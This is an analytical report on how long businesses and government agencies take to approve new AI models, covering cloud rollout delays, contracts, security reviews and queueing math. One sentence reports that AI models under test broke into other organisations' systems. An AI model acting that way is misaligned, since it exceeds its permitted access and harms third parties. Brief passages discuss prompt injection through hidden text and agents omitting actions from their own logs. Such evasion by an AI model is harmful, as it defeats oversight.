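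| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Amazon | 10 July 2025 | 136 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | Amazon | 10 November 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Amazon | 30 June 2026 | 33 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 30 June 2026 | Amazon | 23 July 2026 | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 (two of three models) | 9 July 2026 | Amazon | 24 August 2026 | 46 days |
| GPT-5.6 (all three) | 9 July 2026 | Microsoft | 9 September 2026 | 62 days |
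| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Amazon | 1 September 2026 | None |

Three of these dates come from announcements by AWS, Amazon's cloud business: *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025), *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) and a notice about Fable 5.1 (AWS, 2026). The date for Sonnet 4.5 comes from AWS News' *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now in Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud* (2025), and those for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 come from AI Radar, which summarises AWS announcements. Microsoft's date for GPT-5.6 is in its *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). Two of the public release dates are less certain. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) places Sonnet 5 in the week of 29 June, and the date for Fable 5.1 comes from KNTS's *Anthropic launches Claude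 Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs*.

Anson Biggs' *Frontier AI models reach government faster than ever* (2026), a compilation of release and approval dates, shows a more dramatic difference between GPT-4, which took 17 months to get FedRAMP's High authorisation, and GPT-4o, which took three. The difference comes entirely from their release dates, because both waits ended on the same day. Phillips (2024), in *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service*, announced on 12 August 2024 that Microsoft's whole OpenAI service had High authorisation in its government cloud. In the formula, *t* + *L* was the same for both models and only *r* differed, so the shorter wait is no evidence that approval got faster.

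Microsoft (2023) said on 31 October 2023 that many agencies could already use GPT-4 in its business cloud for unclassified work that didn't involve controlled information. The wait for that work was under eight months.

The delay before Anthropic's models reach Amazon's government cloud has fallen over time from 136 days to none. GPT-5.6 took longer than the Claude models that came just before and after it, so the delay seems to depend on the developer as well as the date. The announcements don't separate time spent on security checks from time spent on engineering or finding enough computing power.

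An agency's existing contract could delay its access to GPT-5.6 by two months. OpenAI offered the models to federal customers through its own FedRAMP-certified service on 10 July. An agency that had approved only Amazon's government cloud waited until 24 August for two of the models, and one that had approved only Microsoft's waited until 9 September.

Google's gaps are harder to measure because Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* gives no arrival dates for models. The guidance was last reviewed on 24 September 2026, when Fable 5.1 was about three weeks old, and its table of models for government security standards includes Fable 5.1.

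More sensitive work doesn't always mean a longer wait. Microsoft (2026) put GPT-5.2 into its clouds for secret and top-secret work on 15 January, about five weeks after OpenAI released the model to the public.

The Department of War has made delivery within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for choosing future models. Of the seven gaps in the table since the start of 2025, only those for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 would meet it, and Opus 4.8 would miss by three days. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a 2026 national security memorandum also gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing processes so that they can adopt advanced models quickly.

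### When the supplier changes the terms

Customers could buy Fable 5 through existing cloud contracts from its first day, but many couldn't use it under their existing approval. Some had contracts for *zero data retention*, under which the supplier doesn't keep their questions or the model's answers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping both for at least 30 days, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this rule to its most capable models on every platform, while older Claude models stayed on the old terms.

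Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms, Babu reported for Reuters, citing The Verge. The lawyers were concerned about customer data and confidential information. Microsoft was selling the same model to customers at the time, according to the Free Press Journal. The terms, rather than a lack of technical access, therefore caused the delay.

When a supplier starts to store data, it can create work well beyond the customer's legal department. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, firms that add another "trusted data vendor" have to notify all their customers and update contracts. They also have internal rules on storing and auditing the data. If an insurer had promised a corporate client that only two named companies would hold its employees' medical reports, it would have to go back to that client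 before using a new model whose supplier stores those reports.

Anthropic responded with a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. It announced the system around the release of Fable 5.1, about 12 weeks after Fable 5, and offered eligible customers zero retention in the meantime. More than 100 companies had helped design the system. A small firm with the same objection would have had much less influence, although it could benefit from the system too.

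### Approval for one model, feature or use

Some organisations review every new model. UC Davis Health sends a replacement model back to its committee, and Michigan Medicine can require a six-month trial. Even with an approved contract, a customer may have to wait for the model to reach its cloud and then for the review to finish. GPT-5.6 took 62 days to reach Microsoft's government cloud, so a six-month trial after that would bring the total wait to about eight months. Reviewers could save time by testing the model elsewhere before it arrives, if they can do so without sensitive data.

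An organization can keep an old model only until the vendor retires it. Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after its commercial launch, and aims to offer the replacement in its government cloud about 30 days before the old one stops working. A review committee that meets monthly would have roughly one meeting to approve the replacement. Microsoft upgrades many customers automatically. When it retired an early version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved these customers to GPT-4.1 without their applying for it. GPT-4.1 was almost a year old by then and far from the newest model.

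Features can also need approval separately from the model. Under Google's government guidance, users can choose between models at both FedRAMP High and Impact Level 4, a Defense Department standard for sensitive unclassified data. Google's research agent, its tool for building agents and its connectors to email and shared files are approved at FedRAMP High, but their Defense Information Systems Agency review for Impact Level 4 was still pending. A defence employee could therefore ask an approved model a question but couldn't yet have it search her email for the answer.

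Similarly, Fable 5.1 was available in Anthropic's government service by 9 September 2026, while Claude Code and Cowork, the tools that let it carry out longer tasks, were still in public testing, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. Anthropic allows customers covered by its American health-data agreement to use its most capable models only in certain products and settings, so a hospital that has approved the chat product can't assume that its approval covers the others.

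Approval for a chat tool therefore does not cover an agent. The insurer's claims assistant can summarise a file under its existing permissions. If a new model could also settle small claims, the finance department would have to decide whether the model may authorise payments, however long the insurer had been using the assistant.

### One agreement for many agencies

A central body can negotiate a contract once and let other organisations order from it. GSA, the agency that runs FedRAMP, does this for AI through its OneGov agreements. In August 2025, it got ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA (2025)), Claude for $1 (GSA (2025)) and Google's Gemini for $0.47 (GSA (2025)). FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that by May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. That figure measures access rather than use, and OpenAI reported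 just over a million users across federal, state and local government.

The agreements were meant to make purchasing faster. An official quoted by GSA said agencies had wanted to "try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Briefly's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says* reports that GSA's chief AI officer described OneGov as a way to buy tools for experiments on low-risk uses. GSA puts the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion but gives no estimate of the time saved.

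A central contract doesn't remove the need for a security review. ChatGPT Enterprise got its Moderate authorisation only in April 2026, more than eight months after the $1 deal. Agencies that required Moderate had to wait for it, so quicker buying didn't let them start sooner. By then, the promotional price had about five months left. Agencies with lower requirements could have started earlier, but every agency still had to decide which of its data the tool could read.

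The promotional deals also ran out. OpenAI's 27-month replacement, due to start on 1 October 2026, gives agencies 50% off and charges them for what they use, with no minimum order. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic's later deal gives 40% off on similar terms. Google's $0.47 deal expired on 15 November, and Will (2026) reported another extension three days later in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. An approval carries over to a new model only while the contract lasts, and an agency that paid almost nothing in the first year now has to find a budget.

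Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, warned that low introductory prices could weaken agencies' bargaining position. By the time a contract came up for renewal, staff would have built months of work around the product, so switching suppliers would be disruptive. This reliance also makes it easier to adopt the supplier's next model than a better one from a competitor.

### Personal accounts

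Employees can skip approval by using their own accounts, often on the day a model comes out. The best figure for government comes from a Thomson Reuters study, cited by FedScoop, in which 27% of government professionals said they had used AI tools their organisation hadn't sanctioned. The true share may be higher, since some people won't admit to breaking a rule. For American businesses, the Census Bureau's figures only suggest that workers use AI in some firms that haven't formally adopted it. Both sources count someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who uses it all day, so neither shows how much work people do this way.

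Unapproved use works best for tasks that fit in a chat window. A claims handler can paste a letter into a chatbot and ask for a plainer version, but the chatbot can't search the claims system or process claims overnight. Her managers also don't know which claims it affected, and there is no log to show a regulator.

Better models may extend that boundary. Microsoft says GPT-6 Astra can operate ordinary software for a person, including programs with no direct connection for AI. If a handler could run such a tool on her work computer, it could open whatever she can open, but nothing else. The insurer could prevent this by controlling what staff install, but a firm that relies on a written policy would have little protection. The insurer would still have to approve any process that depended on the tool.

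### A large jump in capability

If a supplier suddenly releases a model far better than any before it, the insurer's example gives a rough estimate of the wait, assuming each step that has to be repeated takes as long as it did the first time. This probably overestimates the wait for an insurer that already knows the supplier.

| What the new model requires | Insurer with an approved assistant | Insurer starting on release day |
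|---|---|---|
| Nothing new: same task, files and terms | 0 weeks | 22 weeks |
| New contract terms and a new security review | 12 weeks | 22 weeks |
| A new security review and new permissions, for an agent | 18 weeks | 22 weeks |

An existing approval saves all 22 weeks when a new model is used to do the same work better, but only four weeks when it is used as an agent for new work. A large jump in capability would probably make both uses possible. Approved users would get better summaries and code within days, or within about two months in the slower government clouds. Both insurers would get agents later, at nearly the same time.

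Large firms are the most likely to already have an approved product, but one department's contract may not cover the rest of the company. Amodei reports that some large firms take shortcuts in purchasing, which suggests that an insurer starting on release day could also finish in under 22 weeks if it wanted the model enough.

A contract doesn't guarantee access to a model if the supplier or the government restricts it, as has happened with some of the most capable models. In June 2026, US export controls took Fable 5 off the market for about two weeks. When it returned on 1 July, Anthropic's direct customers got it before those who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Info-Tech Research Group. Anthropic's more powerful model, Mythos 5, was still limited to roughly 100 approved American organisations, so everyone else had to wait for it no matter how quickly they could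 approve it.

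## Whether more capable systems shorten or lengthen approval

Approval work is largely reading and writing documents, and language models are good at both. A model can draft a supplier's answers to a security questionnaire, compare a contract with the insurer's usual terms, or list the shared folders that too many people can open. But a more capable product gives reviewers more to worry about, and AI helps companies build more products that need review. The insurer's 22-week approval could therefore get shorter or longer.

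### How much reviewing work AI saves

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested a tool for reviewing debt-collection cases in which the defendant hasn't responded and the court has to decide from the papers alone. A reviewer has to search about 55 pages and check seven legal requirements, such as whether the papers prove who now owns the debt. The tool recommends an answer for each requirement and cites the lines in the file that support it. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those with the tool were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate. The time saving rose to 34% on requirements that took a lot of searching.

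A security analyst does much the same thing when looking through an audit report for evidence of each control, so a saving of a quarter to a third seems a reasonable guess for that part of a review. The saving could be different in a busy office, because the students had more time than the court's own attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports a trial on managing permissions with 162 administrators who manage employees' logins. Those with an AI agent took 43% less time to reach the same accuracy on tasks such as merging access rules and finding gaps in them. The authors work for Microsoft, which makes the agent, and they tested it on the four tasks it was designed for.

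Vendors report much larger gains for AI working alone. In *Better Bill GPT*, Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) timed the review of law firms' invoices for Onit, a legal software company. Lawyers took 194 to 316 seconds per invoice and the fastest model took 3.6, making it 54 to 88 times faster. The best model made the right approval decision 92% of the time, against 72% for experienced lawyers. But if a lawyer spent one minute checking the fastest model's decision on each invoice, the review would be only three to five times faster than without AI.

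Checking has a similar effect on other professional work. OpenAI announced that AI models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of such work, about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that the GDPval paper put GPT-5's speed gain at 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert had reviewed every output and redone the failures. Newer models fail less often, but even if GPT-5 had never failed, review time would have limited the gain to 3.6 times.

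*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found that AI agents could complete substantial parts of an auditor's working papers considerably faster than auditors, but a professional still had to review the result. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) estimates that lawyers who check answers about contracts could save about 30% of their time if AI flagged the answers that needed attention.

Companies are already buying such tools. Petual says more than 50 public companies use its software to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley, the American law on financial controls (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools*). That figure doesn't measure how many hours the software saves.

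### Where the models still make mistakes

In the study closest to an insurer's security review, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) invented a supplier and wrote its answers to 18 security questions. Most answers were reassuring, but some revealed gaps, such as software records that covered only about 85% of the company's programs. Fifty professionals, half of them with at least ten years' experience, and five AI models from 2025 rated the risk from 0 to 10.

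The models consistently rated the risk lower than the professionals did. Since no correct rating exists, the professionals may have been too cautious. Either way, a reviewer that rates the risk lower sends fewer questions back to the supplier and finishes sooner, so an insurer that measured only speed could mistake a more lenient review for a more efficient one.

Models can also compare a company's written policies with a security standard. *ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight small open models that run on an ordinary computer, using ISO 27002, a catalogue of 93 controls that accompanies ISO 27001. With a suitable setup, such models agreed reasonably well with human experts. The leading models would probably do better, but they could still only check whether the policy mentions a control, not whether anyone at the company carries it out.

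Finding sensitive files is another slow part of approval. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) compared a small model with software that looks for fixed patterns, such as the format of a credit card number. The model put 95.0% of the test documents in the right category, compared with 52.7% for the pattern software, but it correctly classified only 68% of medical documents. Medical reports are among the files an insurer most needs to protect, and an insurer with 10,000 of them on its shared drives might have to find about 3,200 another way.

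People also make mistakes when they decide which permissions an AI agent needs. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a model and human labellers made these decisions for 60 invented cases and disagreed on 20 of 688. A review of the 20 found that the humans had been wrong in ten, mostly about high-risk permissions. A model could therefore be useful for checking human decisions, even where the insurer wouldn't let it make them.

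*Lost in Permissions* (2026) used a model in a similar way, to judge whether apps for Microsoft 365 need the access they request. One sales tool, for example, requested permission to read group memberships, which its stated purpose didn't seem to justify. An analyst could ask the supplier about such a request on the first day of a review instead of discovering it in the third week.

The most promising way to handle permissions may be to have a model propose a change and a more predictable program check it. For *CloudFix*, Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) collected 282 faulty access policies that users of Amazon's cloud had posted on a help forum. Their system takes a policy and a list of requests that the policy should allow or refuse. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, finds the lines responsible for the errors. A language model then rewrites the policy and the solver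 tests the new version. If the new version fails, the cycle repeats. The system repaired policies more accurately than a baseline version did.

Someone has to write the list of requests first. At the insurer, one entry might be that motor-claims handlers must not open litigation files. The system can make the access rules match that entry, but the head of litigation has to decide whether the entry is right.

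AI also speeds up some technical work that firms tend to count as a data access problem. *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that matching records between two product catalogues took 1.5 days per make with its system and 10.5 days with spreadsheets.

### How long to check the AI's work

A better model makes fewer mistakes, so a reviewer might expect to spend far less time checking it. Lijo shows why the saving can be small. Suppose a mistake takes κ minutes to find on average and R minutes to fix, and costs c minutes later if nobody catches it. If a share q of the AI's drafts contain a mistake, checking pays only when q is above κ/(c − R), and the best time to spend on each draft is

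κ × ln(q(c − R)/κ).

In Lijo's example, finding a mistake takes 5 minutes and fixing it takes 10, but missing it wastes 600. Checking therefore saves time on average if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

A missed security weakness could take up far more time. Suppose it leads to a breach that takes the insurer 10,000 hours (600,000 minutes) to deal with. Checking would then be worthwhile unless fewer than one draft in 120,000 contained such a mistake. The analyst should spend about 35 minutes on each draft if the model misses something serious in 1% of them, and about 24 minutes if it does so in 0.1%, so a model ten times as reliable would save her only 11 or 12 minutes per draft.

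The insurer can't easily show that a model no longer needs checking. To be 95% confident that the model makes a serious mistake in fewer than one draft in 120,000, the insurer would need to check about 360,000 drafts in a row without finding one. At ten drafts a week, that would take almost 700 years.

The formula assumes that the reviewer knows how often the model is wrong. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer doesn't know, by having an AI model review short briefs with nine figures each. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained mistakes a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used one model and no people, but a busy analyst who has just seen 50 good drafts could easily do the same.

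### What a machine-checked proof can settle

Mathematical proofs could replace some kinds of checking. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs in them that had gone unnoticed for years. A separate program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

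EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that for the specified inputs, all smaller than 64 megabytes, a program will finish normally without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux.

Most business servers have x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers everything an x86 program does on Linux.

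For the insurer, the obvious use of formal verification is in software that opens files from strangers. Its claims assistant reads photographs and PDFs from claimants, and a deliberately malformed photograph might let an attacker take control of the server. A proof about the image library could rule that out much more firmly than a supplier's answer to a questionnaire. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory bugs of this kind, though the share must be much lower in products written in languages that prevent them.

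Many of the insurer's other questions aren't about code.

| Question in the review | Could a proof settle it? |
|---|---|
| Can a damaged file crash the image library or corrupt its memory? | Yes, for the inputs and the type of computer that the proof covers |
| Can a motor-claims handler open a litigation file? | Partly. A proof can show that the access rules forbid it, but someone has to choose the rules and label the files correctly |
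| Can hidden text in a letter mislead the assistant? | Not in general, though a proof could show that the surrounding software gives the assistant no way to make a payment |
| Does the assistant understand policy exclusions? | No, the insurer has to test it on real claims |
| Did the supplier close leavers' accounts on time? | No, an auditor has to look at what staff did |
| How long does the supplier keep claims files, and who pays after a leak? | No, the contract has to say |

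Even where a proof applies, the reviewer has to find out exactly what it proves. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, lists what people still have to trust, including the definitions, the model of the machine and the program that checks the proof. Keles wants people to say which properties of the software have been verified instead of calling it "formally verified". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

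Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a full cryptographic protocol, that review can mean reading a thousand lines of formal code, but it was still much easier than checking the original paper's arguments by hand.

Few insurers employ anyone who could read those thousand lines. An outside body could check the statement once and certify it for every buyer, as auditors do with a SOC 2 report. Until that happens, proofs will probably improve the software more than they shorten an insurer's review of it.

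### From faster work to a faster review

Working time is only part of a review. *Amdahl's law*, a formula from computer design, gives the effect on the whole. If a share p of the elapsed time is work that AI does s times faster, and the rest stays as it was, the whole review goes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a review takes ten weeks, three of them working time. If AI does the work ten times faster, those three weeks shrink to about a day and a half, but the other seven remain. The review takes 7.3 weeks, so it goes only about 1.4 times faster.

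The table shows the speed-up for three shares of working time. The 12% share comes from the earlier example of a five-week security review that took three days of actual work. The 1% share comes from the English hospital data requests, on which the researchers logged 28 hours of their own work over 69 weeks. The first column of results uses the 25.9% saving from the law students' trial.

| Working time as a share of the total | AI saves 25.9% of the work | AI does it ten times faster | AI does it instantly |
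|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.08 times | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 12% | 1.03 times | 1.12 times | 1.14 times |
| 1% | 1.00 times | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |

Once AI does most of the reading, further progress on that task can save very little time. Going from a tenfold speedup to instant reading, for example, hardly shortens approval.

### More capacity and more requests

Amdahl's law holds waiting time fixed, which is roughly right if one analyst uses AI for one review. If her whole team uses it, the team can finish more reviews each week, so the queue gets shorter.

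In a simple queue, where requests arrive at random and a team reviews them one at a time, the mean wait is ρ/(μ(1 − ρ)), where μ is the number of reviews the team can do in a week and ρ is the number of requests a week divided by μ. A team that can do 10 reviews a week could do 13.5 if each took 25.9% less work.

| Reviews the team can do in a week | Requests in a week | Mean wait before a review starts |
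|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.4 weeks |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1.9 weeks |
| 13.5 | 8 | 0.1 weeks |
| 13.5 | 11.4 | 0.4 weeks |
| 13.5 | 13 | 1.9 weeks |

With 8 requests a week and no AI, the average request takes half a week from arrival to finish, of which 0.1 weeks is work and the rest is waiting. If AI saves a quarter of the work on each request, the average total falls to 0.18 weeks, which is 2.75 times faster. Amdahl's law would predict a speedup of only 1.05 times, because it treats the waiting time as fixed. The main benefit of an AI reviewer may therefore be that each request spends less time waiting for earlier ones to finish.

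That benefit disappears if requests grow by 42%, from 8 to 11.4 a week, which brings the wait back to 0.4 weeks. At 13 requests a week, the wait is nearly five times as long as before the team had AI. If requests exceeded 13.5 a week, the queue would keep growing until the team hired more people or refused some requests.

More capable AI could easily increase the number of requests for security review. A claims handler at an insurer can describe a small tool to a coding assistant and have it working by the afternoon, which gives the security team another program to review. Suppliers also create review work when they add AI features to products that the insurer approved years ago. If AI makes security questionnaires almost effortless to answer, buyers may also send longer ones.

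In the search for software flaws, AI has produced work faster than people can deal with it. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities by its own estimate, but specialists had carefully assessed only 1,752 of them when Anthropic reported the results. They judged 90.6% of those to be valid, so most of the remaining findings were probably valid too. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*, Anthropic said that the volunteers and staff who maintain the projects had become a major bottleneck.

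When a committee meets on a fixed schedule, preparing the paperwork faster speeds up only some requests. If the insurer's AI committee meets every 30 days and a model gets the paperwork ready five days sooner, about one request in six will make an earlier meeting and save a month, while the rest will go to the same meeting as before.

### Fixed periods and quick certificates

A better model can't shorten a fixed period, such as a SOC 2 observation window or a tender deadline. These periods change when someone changes the rule, as officials did with several of FedRAMP's requirements. AI could give rule-makers a reason to shorten a period. For example, software that inspects a supplier's systems every hour might persuade buyers to accept three months of evidence instead of six.

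Faster certification may also be worse certification. Fadilpašić's *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk* (2026) reports that most managers in one survey distrusted fast certification, although it helps suppliers win contracts. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market for SOC 2 reports to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it audited Enron. RISCPoint's piece is a company press release, and neither source gives a specific case in which software certified a control it hadn't checked.

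Conventional certificates have missed serious problems too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the software company SolarWinds held both ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attestations while attackers were inside the system that built its products. The attestations gave evidence about how SolarWinds managed security but did not prove that its systems were secure. An AI tool that assembled the same evidence in a day would have been no more likely to find the attackers.

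### Who signs and who pays

After the reviews, a manager has to accept the remaining risk and sign. How long she takes depends partly on what she stands to lose.

Suppose the assistant summarises 50,000 claims a year and misreads an exclusion in one of every thousand. Handlers catch 80% of these mistakes, so ten valid claims are still refused each year. At $20,000 each, the loss is $200,000. A more capable model that made a tenth of the errors would cut the loss to $20,000, and the supplier might then agree to cover all of it. The lawyers would have less to argue about, and the head of claims might sign weeks sooner.

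Good average performance doesn't rule out a rare, expensive error. A model may work well for two years and then misread a newly worded policy exclusion in 500 insurance claims, costing $10 million. Because this could happen even with a very good model, the buyer and vendor still have to agree on who would pay. A long record without such an error would probably help more than a higher test score, but a new model doesn't have that record.

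AI can't take the manager's place. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a way to grade audits of AI agents, and requires the signer to be "a named signatory, never an AI system". One of its examples is an agent that compares purchase orders with invoices and flags anything odd. The audit gets the lowest grade if the agent vouches for its own work, or if the company's audit team checks the work with a second agent that uses the same family of models and the same tools.

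A second agent built on the same model adds little protection because it has the same weaknesses. Suppose a hidden instruction in a supplier's note gets past an agent one time in ten. It would get past two agents with unrelated weaknesses about one time in a hundred, but it could still get past two copies of the same model nearly one time in ten.

An insurer that wanted AI to help review its claims assistant would do better to use a model from a company other than the assistant's supplier. But the insurer would have to get that model approved first, because it would come from another supplier and would read confidential contracts and security reports. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), from the *Better Bill GPT* team, lists security review and control over data among the practical obstacles when legal teams use large models.

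### Agents that can do more

A more capable agent is useful partly because it can act without someone watching each step, but this also makes it riskier. In the claims example, handlers caught 40 of the 50 mistakes made each year. If the insurer let an agent settle claims without them, all 50 would get through instead of ten. The agent would have to make a fifth as many mistakes just to keep the loss the same. Since it could also pay claims that the insurer should refuse, a sensible finance department would want even fewer.

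Wider access also means more permission decisions. The 60 cases in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* averaged between 11 and 12 decisions each. An agent with 40 different tasks would need about 460 decisions at that rate. A model could propose answers to most of them in minutes, leaving data owners to settle the disputed ones.

Reviewers also need better evidence about agents than about ordinary software. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers how a company could show that its agent never sent a document without permission. The auditor needs a record from a system that the agent's team doesn't control, such as the gateway that all outgoing email passes through, because the agent might have left something out of its own log. They also need proof that someone approved the particular recipient and attachment in advance. An insurer whose gateway doesn't keep such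 records would have to start keeping them before the agent could pass review.

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. There is little sign in published approval times that buyers responded with stricter reviews. In Vertice's purchasing records, security approval took about as long in July to September as it had at the start of the year. Those records cover all kinds of software, so a slowdown for AI agents might not be visible in them. FedRAMP's director warned suppliers after one of the incidents, but the warning added no new step to the review. In April, before any of this happened, many firms were already restricting what their agents could do.

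The clearest case of greater capability lengthening approval is Anthropic's 30-day data retention policy. It applied only to the company's most capable models, so customers who had approved older ones had to review new terms.

### Doing the work and wanting the product

Most of these effects so far have been direct. The model does part of the review, or its reliability or power changes what reviewers find. Better AI also affects approval time indirectly, by making people want it sooner.

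This impatience can shorten parts of approval that AI can't do itself. For example, Amodei describes large firms taking shortcuts to buy Claude Code, which didn't involve AI reading any contracts. A model that was only slightly better might have much the same direct effect on the review without prompting a chief executive to hurry it.

However, impatience doesn't give the security team more time for reviews. Suppose the team can do 10 reviews a week and gets 8 requests, two of them for AI tools. Requests wait 0.4 weeks on average. If the AI tools go first, their average wait falls to 0.1 weeks, but the wait for the other six requests rises to 0.5, so the average over all eight is still 0.4. The insurer gets its claims assistant a day and a half sooner, and the payroll department waits an extra half-day for its new software.

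Hurrying can also save time by leaving out checks. The insurer loses nothing if the chief executive's call gets an overdue signature, but if the call leads an analyst to skip testing the assistant with letters written to fool it, the insurer saves a few days and may not discover a weakness until a claimant has found it.
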